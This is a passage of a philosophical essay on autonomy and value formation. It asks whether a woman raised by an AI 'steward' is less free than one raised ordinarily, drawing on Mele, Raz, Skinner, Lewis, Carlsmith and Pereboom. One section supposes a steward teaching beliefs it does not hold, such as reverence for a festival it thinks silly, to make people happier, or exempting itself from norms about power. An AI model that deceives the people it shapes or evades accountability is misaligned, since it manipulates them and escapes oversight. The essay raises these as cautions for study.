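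As Weimer explains, Mele holds that a person does not have a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it. Mele counts her as compelled if she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, the bypassing has left her practically unable to shed it, and she did not arrange the bypassing herself. These capacities include assessing and revising her values in light of reasons. Unlike a good argument, which relies on these capacities, the dean's brainwashing bypasses them.

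The main objection is that everyone starts with values they had no capacity to control. Cyr argues that children begin with a character they owe entirely to luck, so if people can be responsible for anything, they must at some point have been responsible for acts that came from such a character. He sees no relevant difference between such a child and Beth just after the brainwashing. He concludes that Beth is responsible for her evening's work, but less so than Ann, because Beth had less control over becoming the sort of person who would do it.

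Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, replies that there is a difference even for children. He imagines Mickey, a nice boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, because he had already learned something from the results of his behaviour and was unlikely to do anything nasty without the manipulators. Others think the values a child starts with are pure luck, whoever supplies them. Mele regards adults as the strongest cases, because they have long-standing values for a manipulator to overturn.

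Unlike Beth, Bea had no such values. The steward never replaced an earlier self with a new one, and it worked through teachers, books and companions, which engaged her judgement as it grew. Mele's theory therefore gives little reason to deny that she is autonomous.

However, whether someone is practically unable to shed a value depends partly on how likely she is to meet circumstances that would free her from it. Bea's steward knows which events would send her to sea and could keep them out of her valley. Bea might then be stuck with her wish in a way that Ana is not, even though their minds are identical. This would not be compulsion on Mele's account, since no bypassing produced it.

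### Having options, and being independent of others

A person can have a sound mind and have formed her values without manipulation, yet still be unable to run her life. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes a man who has fallen into a pit and can choose only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He also describes a woman on a desert island where a wild animal hunts her day and night, so all her choices are about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, however well they reflect, because neither has an adequate range of options.

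Raz sets three conditions for autonomy. A person must have the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out. She must have an adequate range of options, some important and some trivial. And she must be free from coercion and manipulation by other people, which Raz calls independence.

It is hard to say how many options are adequate. A nun who has spent her life in one convent may have chosen it freely but have few options left. Raz thinks that variety matters more than number, but that does not tell us how much variety is enough. The condition of independence is also hard to apply without a theory of manipulation. For Raz, manipulation includes distorting how someone forms her preferences as well as how she makes a decision.

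Independence matters for the comparison argument because only other agents can violate it. A drought may leave a farmer with fewer options than a tyrant would, but it does not subject him to anyone's will. Culture as a whole is not an agent, so it can't violate independence either, although the parents, priests and officials within it can. A steward is an agent, so its choices about Bea's childhood could count as manipulation.

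### Relational theories

Feminist philosophers have developed relational theories of autonomy, which give other people a larger role. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), sort these theories in two ways.

Theories of autonomy differ on the role of relationships. On causal theories, relationships help to produce autonomy or damage it. Jennifer Nedelsky observes that relationships with parents, teachers and friends, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous. Her observation supports the permissive reading. On constitutive theories, certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so a person who lacks them lacks autonomy however well she thinks.

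Theories of autonomy also disagree about whether it matters what a person values. Procedural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Christman's, require only that she reflects in the right way, so a woman who has thought hard about it can autonomously choose a life of obedience. Marilyn Friedman's theory allows this too, although she regards such a woman as less autonomous than one who rejects obedience. Substantive theories add a requirement about values. Hill thinks the deferential wife in his example fails to treat herself as a moral equal. Susan Wolf requires an ability to recognise what is right, and gives the example of JoJo, a dictator's son who has grown up to admire his father's cruelty and lacks that ability.

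Procedural theories give weight to people's own view of their lives, but they seem to count Benson's student and the deferential wife as autonomous. Substantive theories avoid that result but risk confusing governing oneself with living rightly. A thief can plan his own career with great independence and still live wrongly.

Marina Oshana's theory is constitutive but does not require anyone to have particular values. She holds that a person is autonomous when she has real power and authority over the matters central to her life. On this view, the deferential wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Oshana also describes a woman under the Taliban who can't earn a living, has no custody of her children and may not travel without a male relative's permission. This woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses her life, because she does not control it. Conversely,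 a newly released prisoner who can think competently is autonomous, even if he would rather go back to prison.

Oshana's critics reply that her theory leaves out too much of what people do under bad conditions. Diana Meyers points to rebels who flourish when they have rules to fight. Andrea Westlund compares two women who accept a subordinate position for religious reasons. One is ready to answer other people's criticisms and the other isn't, and Westlund thinks the first may well be governing herself. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* objects that neither Oshana's theory nor Westlund's can explain the agency of women in Egypt's mosque movement, who aim to perfect their moral capacities rather than to govern themselves.

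Serene Khader (2020) doubts that examples can decide between theories of autonomy, because philosophers disagree about the examples. Some feminists see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see the same person as a clear case of its loss.

Mackenzie proposes that the rival theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make decisions that matter. *Self-governance* is having the skills to make and live by those decisions. *Self-authorisation* is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. The Taliban woman could have plenty of skill but little opportunity. On this view, "Is Bea autonomous?" may have no single answer, although Mackenzie leaves open how much each dimension counts.

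### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to a restricted set of options. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that he never wanted them. For Elster, he does this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. If the fox had tasted the grapes and found them sour, his preference would not be adaptive, because he would have learned something about them.

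Elster's fox wanted the grapes at first, but Martha Nussbaum is interested in people who may never have wanted anything better because they have known nothing else. She describes Vasanti, a poor woman in India who put up with her husband's violence for years. Vasanti thought the violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concludes that what people say they want is a poor guide to what a society owes them. She proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do or be, including being safe from assault and getting an education. If lifelong habit has kept someone from asking for these, a government should not treat her silence as a reason to withhold them.

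Khader agrees that outsiders may sometimes question such preferences, and she too relies on an idea of flourishing. But she denies that a person with adaptive preferences must lack autonomy. People with few options often make careful bargains. Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi women in India who live in seclusion and wear the veil in public. They know that they lose education and freedom of movement by doing so, but they also value the standing it gives them. Calling these women unfree overlooks their reasoning. Khader's test is whether a preference conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to work out with the people concerned what should change, rather than decide for them.

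In practice the two philosophers would often support the same school or women's shelter, but they disagree on what an outsider may conclude about the woman. If bad conditions have made her a poor judge of her own life, there is a case for overruling her, whereas if she has judged well among poor options, the case is for giving her better ones.

Ana and Bea do not have adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, since both could go to sea and neither rejected it for being out of reach. It would be different if a steward closed the harbour and then raised a generation with no interest in ships. Elster's definition does not fit this case exactly, because the steward makes the adjustment rather than the person's own mind, but it is hard to see why that should make it more acceptable. Nussbaum and Khader could both object if life without ships was a bad one, but they would find it harder to object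 if it was just as good.

### Forming children and reshaping adults

Most of these theories apply to people who can already reflect. A newborn hasn't endorsed any values and has no critical capacities that an influence could bypass. Someone still has to raise her, and the theories give little guidance on how.

Feinberg answered that children have a "right to an open future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he meant rights that adults can exercise and that someone must keep in trust until a child grows up. A baby cannot yet exercise her right to walk where she likes, but anyone who cuts off her legs violates that right in advance. The adults who look after her are like trustees and should aim to send her into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

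Taken literally, the aim of keeping every option open for a child is impossible. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day cannot spend those hours swimming, and a childhood that kept every career open would prepare her for none of them. Some opportunities also depend on a narrow upbringing. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. More schooling would have made it easier for the children to become engineers, but perhaps harder for them to live as Amish farmers.

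Feinberg suggested that parents should follow the child's natural tendencies, so that a musical child gets music. This narrows the choice, but many tendencies are vague, and upbringing begins to affect them almost at once. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that children have no such distinctive right. He thinks that where claims made in its name are justified, the child's interests or other rights already justify them.

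A more modest version still seems defensible. Those who raise children should give them the skills to assess what they were taught, and enough knowledge of other lives to make leaving possible. Ana's parents and Bea's steward could both do this, and a steward might do it better, since it would notice sooner that a child was musical. The requirement would rule out any steward or parents who kept children ignorant of the coast.

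Reshaping an adult is harder to justify. Nobody has to do it, since an adult can go on living with the values she has. She can also say whether she wants to change, and ignoring her answer overrides a judgement that a newborn can't make. In Beth's case, the dean also destroyed values that she had spent years working out. Her enjoyment of her new life doesn't justify what he did, because the brainwashers produced that enjoyment too.

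The objection is to changing adults in ways that bypass their judgement, not to influencing them at all. A public health campaign that gives a smoker reasons to stop leaves the decision to her, and immigrants often come to share some of their new neighbours' views without anyone wronging them. There is also no sharp boundary between children and adults. A girl of twelve has some settled values and some ability to defend them, so overriding her needs more justification than teaching a child of two.

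The distinction matters for how a steward would begin, because the first people to live under one would be adults whose values came from elsewhere. If it set out to make them want what it thought best for them, it would be in the dean's position, however good its aims. Their grandchildren would be in Bea's position and would not have suffered the kind of wrong the dean committed.

### What the theories imply for Ana and Bea

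The table assumes that both women reflect competently, are content with their wish to teach, and could go to sea if they wanted to.

| Theory | Is Ana autonomous? | Is Bea? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawson's argument, applied to autonomy | No | No | Neither chose her first values. |
| Frankfurt: endorsement | Yes | Yes | Both stand behind the wish, and its origin is irrelevant. |
| Dworkin: endorsement through independent reflection | Yes | Probably | The steward's teaching seems to have improved her critical faculties rather than subverted them. |
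| Christman: no alienation | Yes | Yes, unless the truth about her past would turn her against the wish itself | They have the same mind but different pasts to react to. |
| Mele: no bypassing | Yes | Probably | The steward worked through her judgement and replaced no earlier values. |
| Raz: abilities, options and independence | Yes | Unclear | Their abilities and options match, but the steward may have manipulated her. |
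| Wolf: ability to recognise what is right | Yes | Yes | They have the same ability. |
| Oshana: control over one's own life | Yes, if nobody in the valley controls it for her | Doubtful | The steward has the final say over the conditions of her life. |
| Mackenzie: three dimensions | Yes on all three | Yes on self-governance and self-authorisation, doubtful on self-determination | She has Ana's skills and self-regard, but perhaps less real power to decide. |

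Frankfurt's and Wolf's theories provide no way to distinguish the two women, because they depend only on features of a person's mind and the women's minds are identical in the story. The adapted version of Strawson's argument doesn't either, because it implies that every unchosen origin undermines autonomy equally. Dworkin and Mele could in principle distinguish the women, but they would find little to object to in the steward's ordinary methods. On all these views, the women are on a par, as the permissive reading requires, at least for this steward and this way of raising a child.

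Christman's verdict depends on a reaction Bea has never had, and the steward would know that reaction in advance. A careful steward could therefore raise only people who would not mind how their values were formed. They would technically pass the test, but passing would then be rather poor evidence of autonomy.

Raz and Oshana give the most promising reasons for thinking that Bea is worse off, and either reason can apply without the other. Suppose the steward disappears on Bea's thirtieth birthday. Oshana's doubt no longer applies, since nobody now has the final say over Bea's life, but Raz's reason still does if the steward manipulated her as a child. Now suppose instead that Ana, at thirty, moves to a valley with a steward. The history of her values hasn't changed, and no one has manipulated her. Yet Oshana would have the same doubt about her as about Bea, because it concerns who is in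 charge now (a worry about what political philosophers call domination), not who raised her.

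## Is a planned culture worse than an unplanned one?

A steward planned Bea's childhood, and nobody planned Ana's. The suspicion that planning makes people like Bea worse off is much older than AI. In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes a private tutor who arranges a boy's surroundings so that he learns from what look like accidents, and who hardly ever gives him an order. To teach Emile about property, the tutor helps him plant beans where the gardener has already sown melons, and the gardener angrily digs up the beans. When Emile is old enough to marry, they travel in search of a wife for him, though the tutor has already found her.

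Rousseau thought that a person loses freedom by depending on other people but not by depending on things. A child accepts that there are no more biscuits but resents an adult who refuses him one, so the tutor he describes disguises his decisions as facts about the world. Rousseau recommends that teachers let the pupil believe he is in charge while they really are, because no subjection is so complete as one that looks like freedom.

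### Skinner's case for planning

The psychologist B. F. Skinner quoted Rousseau's advice in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) and added that a teacher's benevolence does not guarantee that he will use his power well. Skinner still wanted psychologists to do for whole societies roughly what the tutor did for Emile.

Skinner had become known for his experiments on rats and pigeons. He studied operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less likely to be repeated. If a pigeon gets grain whenever it pecks a disc, it will peck the disc more often. Skinner believed the same process explains most of what people do.

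In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), visitors tour a community of about a thousand people whose founder, Frazier, has designed nearly every part of their lives. Small children learn self-control by looking after a sugar-dusted lollipop, which they may eat later if they haven't licked it all morning. Adults work about four hours a day, and a small board of unelected Planners runs the community. Frazier denies that anyone is really free, there or elsewhere, but says the members feel free because they are doing what they want. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* described the citizen Skinner hoped for as someone who refrains from polluting or rioting because conditioning has made him want what serves the group, not because he knows the consequences would be bad.

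Skinner argued that there is no uncontrolled state to protect. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 5* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021) reproduces his central claim that refusing to control people leaves control to the rest of their environment rather than to the people themselves. If parents decline to influence how their son spends his evenings, his friends and the makers of slot machines will influence him instead. Some of these influences are accidental, and others come from people who care about him much less than his parents do. Skinner also thought that people overlook control that feels pleasant. For example, they resent a tax but happily buy state lottery tickets, although the government gets their money either way.

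He was right that an unplanned culture can be terrible. No government designed foot-binding, and it crippled Chinese girls for centuries. Nor is planning foreign to ordinary cultures. In 1928 the Turkish government replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one, and Turkish children have grown up reading a planned alphabet ever since. Suppose that two valleys have the same school timetable, which a committee drew up in one and which grew out of habit in the other. If the pupils learn the same things and the villagers can change either timetable just as easily, it is hard to see why the committee's pupils would be less free. Planning as such therefore fails the test for a difference in kind. (Whether it matters that someone intended a particular child to have particular values is a separate question.)

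Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that long-lived customs reflect the experience of many generations, including lessons nobody could state, and that a planner who discards them will lose more than he realizes. This is a good reason to distrust Frazier, but a weaker reason to distrust a superintelligence, which might understand a custom better than the people who follow it. A cautious one would still want to leave many customs alone until it did.

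Skinner's conclusion also goes further than his argument. Even if something always influences people, it may matter how many influences there are and whether they agree. Ana's parents loved the valley, but her aunt might have come home full of stories about the coast. A child has to weigh conflicting influences against each other, whereas a single planner can make them all agree. If planning is better than accident, that is a reason for somebody to plan, but not a reason to give one planner the final say. An AI that only advised the valley's school could supply the same knowledge.

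People who live in a planned culture may redesign it if they have the power to. In 1967, readers of Skinner's *Walden Two* founded Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia modelled on the novel. Its members kept Skinner's planners and labour credits but soon dropped most of the behaviourism.

### Who controls, and for what?

Carl Rogers, one of the founders of modern psychotherapy, accepted that psychology was learning to predict and control behaviour. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, he said that the science was finding more and more laws of the form "if these conditions exist, this behaviour will follow", and that few people saw how serious the resulting ethical and political problems were. He raised those problems with Skinner in *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956), an exchange published in the journal *Science*.

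Rogers asked who would do the controlling and what ends they would pursue. Psychologists might discover how to make children obedient or inventive, but they could not determine by experiment which to aim for, so they would have to choose a goal before the science could help. If a society then conditioned everyone to pursue that goal, it would be stuck with its first choice, since the people who might have found a better goal would have learned to want the old one.

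He was not against all influence. As a therapist he tried to create conditions, such as warmth and acceptance, that he expected to make his clients more independent. But he wanted them to be able to choose their own goals, and he did not want to know in advance what they would choose.

Skinner replied that the therapist had not given up control. If a client decided his goal in life was to become a better liar or to murder his boss, Rogers would step in. Where Rogers did hold back, the client's religious training, friends and group customs would shape his choices, just as Rogers's own past had shaped his preference for independence.

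This reply shows that Rogers was aiming at a result, but his result still differs from Frazier's. One teacher may aim to make a girl want to teach in the valley, while another aims to make her able to compare teaching with going to sea. Both influence her, but the second leaves her something to decide. Even a strict behaviourist could measure the difference, for example by seeing how many new facts or arguments would change her mind.

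Skinner's answers to the question of who controls were less convincing. In the novel, the Planners serve limited terms, have no police and live under the arrangements they make for everybody else. Later he thought the question was badly put. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 32*, he wanted people to ask which cultural conditions lead some people to act like tyrants and others like people of good will. The answer would be useful, but whoever used it to set up those conditions would be the controller, so Rogers's question would still apply.

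Skinner also used the word *countercontrol* for the ways controlled people push back, such as strikes. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 17* records his view that countercontrol works but leads at best to "a kind of uneasy equilibrium". He hoped that an explicitly designed culture could go beyond the immediate interests of both sides, though someone who trusts the designers less might prefer the equilibrium.

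The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the science in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971, on chomsky.info). The essay separates Skinner's laboratory work on conditioning from his speculations about human behaviour, and finds little scientific support for the speculations. In a laboratory, "reinforcement" means something definite, such as a pellet of food. But if a composer spends years on music that nobody will play, saying that he must find composing reinforcing adds nothing to saying that he likes to compose. Chomsky had made the same complaint about Skinner's theory of language in 1959. The 1971 essay also compares Skinner's book to a Rorschach test, because some readers had seen totalitarianism in it and others had seen reason and science.

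Chomsky's criticism damages Skinner's claim that psychologists already had, or nearly had, a technology of behaviour. Later evidence mostly supports Chomsky. For example, China's new textbooks changed students' opinions only modestly, even though the state controlled the exams. But none of this contradicts Skinner's claim that a neglected child will pick up her values from somebody. A steward might also have the science that Skinner lacked. If human nature firmly limits what people can come to want, even a steward couldn't give them any values it liked. But Bea's steward only had to choose between two lives that a girl like her might have wanted anyway.

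### Lewis's birds

*The Abolition of Man* (Lewis, 1944) argues that the danger lies in the planners' relation to the values they teach. Lewis begins with an English textbook that discusses a tourist who called a waterfall sublime, and tells pupils that he was only talking about his own feelings. Lewis thought that a boy who absorbed this would come to believe, without ever having considered the question, that all judgements of value are mere reports of feeling.

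Lewis contrasts this with what he calls the *Tao*, Chinese for "the Way". He means the doctrine that some attitudes really are right responses to the world and others wrong, together with the traditional morality that he finds in Confucius, Plato, the Jewish law and many other places. People inside this tradition can improve it. An abolitionist who quotes the golden rule to a slave owner appeals to a rule the owner already accepts. Lewis compares such reformers to a great poet who changes his language out of love for it, and contrasts them with a theorist who wants to overhaul its spelling for the convenience of business.

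Lewis's main contrast is between two kinds of teacher. A Roman father who believes that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and who teaches his son to believe it, is giving the boy the best he has. Another teacher might think this is nonsense but find it useful for young men to believe it. Lewis compares the first teacher to grown birds teaching their young to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper, who treats the birds in one way or another "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". The grown birds fly too, and flying is good for their young for the same reason that it is good for them. The poultry-keeper may feed his hens well, but he doesn't live by the rules he makes for them.

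Lewis then imagines that a future generation perfects the science of forming minds, and a few hundred of its members, the Conditioners, decide what everyone born after them will value. He argues that this would give some people power over others, and above all one generation power over all later ones, rather than give humanity power over its own nature. The last people on earth would have wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would have decided long before how they would use them.

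Lewis argues that the Conditioners could not simply choose to do good. They can produce any conscience they like in their descendants, so they have to decide which to produce. They cannot consult their own sense of duty, because they regard it as one more product of conditioning and must decide whether to keep producing it. The same goes for benevolence and for concern about the survival of the species. The only motives they cannot explain away are those that never depended on being thought right, such as the wish to scratch an itch. They will therefore act on whatever impulses they happen to have, which depend on heredity, digestion, the weather and so on. Some of these impulses may be kind, but the Conditioners will have no reason to favour the kind ones, so chance will rule them and, through them, everybody else.

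Lewis's argument has a weak step, because people can know that their sense of duty has causes without rejecting it. A doctor may know exactly which hormones make her love her baby, and have the drugs to stop it, and still be sure she shouldn't take them. Lewis would probably answer that she still thinks her love is fitting, so she hasn't left the *Tao*. But in that case people can have a complete science of conscience and stay inside morality, and his conclusion applies only to those who have the science and also believe that nothing is really good.

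### Does Lewis need objective moral truth?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Lewis in a 2024 essay, *On the abolition of man*. Lewis's book interested him because he thought it fairly plausible that advanced AI would soon put some people in roughly the Conditioners' position. He separates two possibilities that Lewis tends to treat as one.

Suppose first that there is an objective moral truth and the Conditioners don't believe in it. They might then do terrible things. Even if they did the right things, they would do so because they wanted to, not because they recognised a standard that applied to everyone. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously, although he leans towards thinking there is no such truth.

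If there are no moral truths, Lewis's argument applies to far more people than the Conditioners. The Roman father is also passing on something he merely happens to value, and so is any mother who teaches her daughter to share. Carlsmith considers whether parents could avoid this by teaching a child only what she herself would endorse. They can't, because a small child doesn't yet have settled views. So on Lewis's terms, everyone who brings up a child is a poultry-keeper. That conclusion would be frightening, but this is no evidence that moral truths exist. Carlsmith thinks the conclusion shows that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad.

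To narrow it he uses an imaginary case. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will care only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to exist. If you divert the boulder, you have settled what values the new person will have, but you haven't broken into Alice's house at night and altered her brain. Carlsmith thinks that Lewis conflates creating a person who will have certain values with forcing new values on someone who already has others. (He also denies that Bob is any less free because someone chose him for his values, which bears on intention more than on planning.)

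Carlsmith also rejects the claim that people who can alter their own conscience have nothing left to judge by. If someone offered to make us love cruelty instead of joy, we could refuse because we love joy now and can see that the change would lead to cruelty. We can coherently use our present values to judge a proposal to replace them. This seems right, and it answers a weak step in Lewis's argument, because it means the Conditioners need not end up ruled by their bodily impulses. But it doesn't show that they may decide for everyone else, since being clear about what you love doesn't give you the right to impose it on other people's descendants.

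Objective moral truth would not settle that question either. Carlsmith points out that Christians need not endorse inquisitions, and that knowing the true values would not make it acceptable to pin people down and rewire them until they agreed. Much of what is wrong with the poultry-keeper would therefore still be wrong without the *Tao*. It matters whether people consent to an influence, whether they understand it, whether they could have refused it, and whether it works by giving them something to think about or by changing their brains directly. These norms have exceptions. Carlsmith thinks that if a Nazi is about to kill five children, it is permissible to stop him with a dart that permanently makes him kind. Firing the same dart at a harmless woman who likes stacking paperclips in her garden would be quite different.

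Carlsmith admits that someone could also tyrannise the future without brainwashing anybody. His example is a dictator who fills it with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime. None would have lost earlier values, and none would complain.

Carlsmith's last argument brings him close to Skinner. If we decline to influence what future people value, other people or blind natural processes will do it instead. Other people have no better claim to decide than we have. Natural processes don't aim at good outcomes, and they produced smallpox. But Carlsmith grants a point Skinner tended to miss, that leaving things to nature avoids one kind of wrong even if the results are worse. Nature cannot oppress anyone, because oppression requires an agent on both sides.

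### A steward that learned its values from people

A steward could have any values that are good for people to live under, but suppose this one's designers trained it on what people have written and on their judgements of right and wrong. It now holds itself to the values it learned. It decides that the valley's school should teach kindness and courage because it thinks they are good, for much the same reasons a thoughtful villager would give.

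This steward is a teacher by the standard that Lewis thought most important. Lewis says that if the Conditioners accepted the *Tao*, they would be "still its subjects" and no longer the makers of conscience. It shouldn't matter that the steward is a machine, since Lewis gives no reason why only human beings could be subject to a moral law. Nor does it matter much that the steward can't do everything it teaches, just as a celibate priest can prepare couples for marriage.

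It does matter whether the steward believes what it teaches. Suppose it thinks the valley's harvest festival is silly but raises Bea to revere it, because people with such festivals are less lonely. Its aim is kind and it may be right about the effect, but it is treating her as the poultry-keeper treats his hens. One test is whether the steward could tell Bea its real reasons without destroying her belief. If it had taught her to enjoy the festival because it brings people together, she could learn that and still enjoy it. An aligned steward might often be tempted to teach things it doesn't believe, since false beliefs can make people happier.

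A steward that is subject to the same values must also be subject to the ones about power. Most human traditions teach that rulers should keep their promises and listen to the people they rule. If a steward taught Bea to respect other people's decisions but exempted itself, it would be bound by only part of what it had learned.

Somebody also had to choose which human values the steward would learn. Human traditions conflict, and people within a single tradition can disagree, as when the Druze wives appealed to fairness against their husbands' authority. Designers who picked whatever values would make people easiest to manage would be Lewis's Conditioners, and the steward would be their tool, even if it sincerely believed what they had taught it. Even conscientious designers would pass on their generation's mistakes. A steward trained on European writing from 1700 would probably have found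 slavery acceptable. Lewis's reformers could correct such an error from within their tradition, and a steward could too if it had learned how people come to criticise their own traditions as well as the traditions themselves. That ability would partly answer Rogers's worry about being stuck with a first choice, although the steward would then be doing the choosing.

Lewis says the Conditioners would be new in two ways, in standing outside all values and in having irresistible power, and he treats the first as more important. Yet he is also thankful that the educational schemes of Plato and Locke came to so little, and he credits the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children. Plato is one of his main sources for the *Tao*. He was a teacher in Lewis's sense and believed in what he wanted to teach, but Lewis was still glad that families could ignore him. A steward with human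 values would be like Plato, except that nobody could ignore it. Lewis's main argument gives no reason to object to such a steward, but his relief at Plato's failure suggests that he would have objected anyway.

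## Are people less free when someone intended them to have their values?

Bea's steward wanted Bea in particular to become a woman who would teach in the valley, whereas a committee can plan a school timetable without any particular pupil in mind. To find out whether the steward's purpose makes her less free, we have to keep everything else the same. Suppose that in another version the steward sends the same teacher in the same year, but only because no other teacher is available. It still knows that Bea will want to stay, but it would have been just as pleased if she had wanted to go to sea. Her childhood and the woman she becomes are the same in both versions, so if she is less free in one of them, the steward's purpose must be the reason.

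Philosophers have invented many cases like Bea's, but usually to examine whether people can act freely and be responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Compatibilists believe they can, and incompatibilists deny it. In a *manipulation argument*, an incompatibilist describes someone who meets all the compatibilist's conditions for freedom, but only because somebody else arranged it. If that person is not free, and determinism is no better for freedom than manipulation, then nobody in a deterministic world is free.

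These arguments are mainly about whether people deserve blame or praise, which is not quite the same as autonomy. The deferential wife who lives by her husband's wishes may lack autonomy and still deserve blame for lying to please him. But both debates concern what makes an action or a value a person's own, so the cases also help us think about Bea.

### Professor Plum

The best-known manipulation argument comes from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. It has four cases, and in each of them Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, quotes Pereboom's description of Plum's state of mind. He has no irresistible urge to kill, and he approves of the desire he acts on. He would have decided differently if his reasons had been different, and he usually lets morality restrain him when he has little to gain. Only the origin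 of his selfish reasoning changes:

1. **Button.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would.
2. **Programme.** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will often reason selfishly.
3. **Upbringing.** Plum's community trains him from childhood to reason selfishly.
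4. **Ordinary life.** Nobody manipulates Plum. He grows up normally in a deterministic world, and earlier events lead him to reason as he does.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the button case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in ordinary life either. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum is never responsible is that a deterministic process beyond Plum's control produces his action in all four cases.

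The programme case is close to Bea's and the upbringing case to Ana's, but neither matches exactly. Bea's steward aimed at a particular result, as the neuroscientists did, but it used teachers and books rather than brain surgery. Ana's valley is much less strict than a community that drills its children in selfishness. The series also never changes intention alone, so someone who thinks Plum is freer after a strict upbringing than after programming might be reacting to the neuroscientists' aims or to their methods.

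Pereboom has tried to remove only the intention. He imagines that a machine that formed by chance does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did, and he thinks Plum would be no more responsible than before. If he is right, the neuroscientists' intentions made no difference to Plum's responsibility.

### Ernie

Alfred Mele's account of autonomy depends on whether an influence bypassed a person's judgement, but he has also described a designer who acts before the person exists, when there is no judgement to bypass. Cova quotes the story in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, and she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote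 atom by atom. Ernie grows up sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he considers the action that will bring about the event, decides that it is best, and does it.

The zygote argument has two premises:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.

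It follows that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility. Mele himself is agnostic about compatibilism.

The second premise resembles the parity claim that the comparison argument needs on its permissive reading. Ernie would be much like Bea, and a man who grew from an identical zygote after an ordinary conception would be much like Ana. The main difference between the cases is that Diana withdraws once she has made Ernie, while Bea's steward stays in the valley.

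Kearns, in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), distinguishes several ways of understanding the argument and concludes that none of them threatens compatibilism. If Ernie is unfree because earlier events determined his actions, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. If he is unfree because Diana manipulated him, nothing follows about people whom nobody manipulated. Similarly, if determinism makes Bea unfree, then Ana is just as unfree, provided that events determined her life too. Only the explanation that appeals to Diana's manipulation would make Bea less free than Ana.

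John Martin Fischer tests that explanation in *Zygote Argument Remixed* by leaving out the goddess, Diana. He supposes that a couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way but with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are completely irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. That seems right about John and Mary, but a critic could answer that they only hoped Ernie would act as they intended, whereas Diana made sure he would.

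In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous about what Ernie will do. If she had given him free will, she ought to worry that he might not use it as she would like. Her calm suggests to Todd that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. But Diana is calm because she knows what Ernie will do, whatever she wants him to do. A goddess who knew everything Ana would ever do, and had no wishes about it, would be just as calm.

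### What the replies imply for Bea

Michael McKenna defends what he calls a hard-line reply to Pereboom. He starts from the case set in ordinary life rather than the case in which scientists press a button. A compatibilist sees no reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary case, and if neighbouring cases are alike, there is no reason to deny it in the others either. In the words of the subtitle of McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, a hard-liner "takes it on the chin", because he must accept that a man may be responsible moments after scientists have altered his brain. McKenna says that he is alone in answering Pereboom this way. Other compatibilists give soft-line replies, which look for a relevant difference between the cases. He thinks this is a mistake, since Pereboom can usually rewrite a case to remove the difference.

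The hard-line reply helps the comparison argument. If Ana is free, so is Bea, and the steward's purpose makes no difference. But the reply would also count Bea as free if the steward had pressed a button in her brain. Anyone who uses it to defend the gentle steward has to explain what is wrong with pressing the button without saying that it makes Bea unfree. That may be possible, since one can wrong a person without reducing her freedom, for example by reading her diary.

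Most soft-line replies give no reason to think Bea is unfree either. Fischer holds that Plum is responsible in the programme case but not in the button case, because people are responsible only when they act from a way of reasoning that is their own. Pereboom answers in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Plum's reasoning is as much his own in one case as in the other. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also objects only to the button case, arguing that direct manipulation interferes with Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. Fischer's reply and this one apply only to manipulating someone's brain just before he acts, which Bea's steward never did. Harry Frankfurt similarly allowed that even a devil could give someone a stable character and leave him free, provided the devil did not keep altering it.

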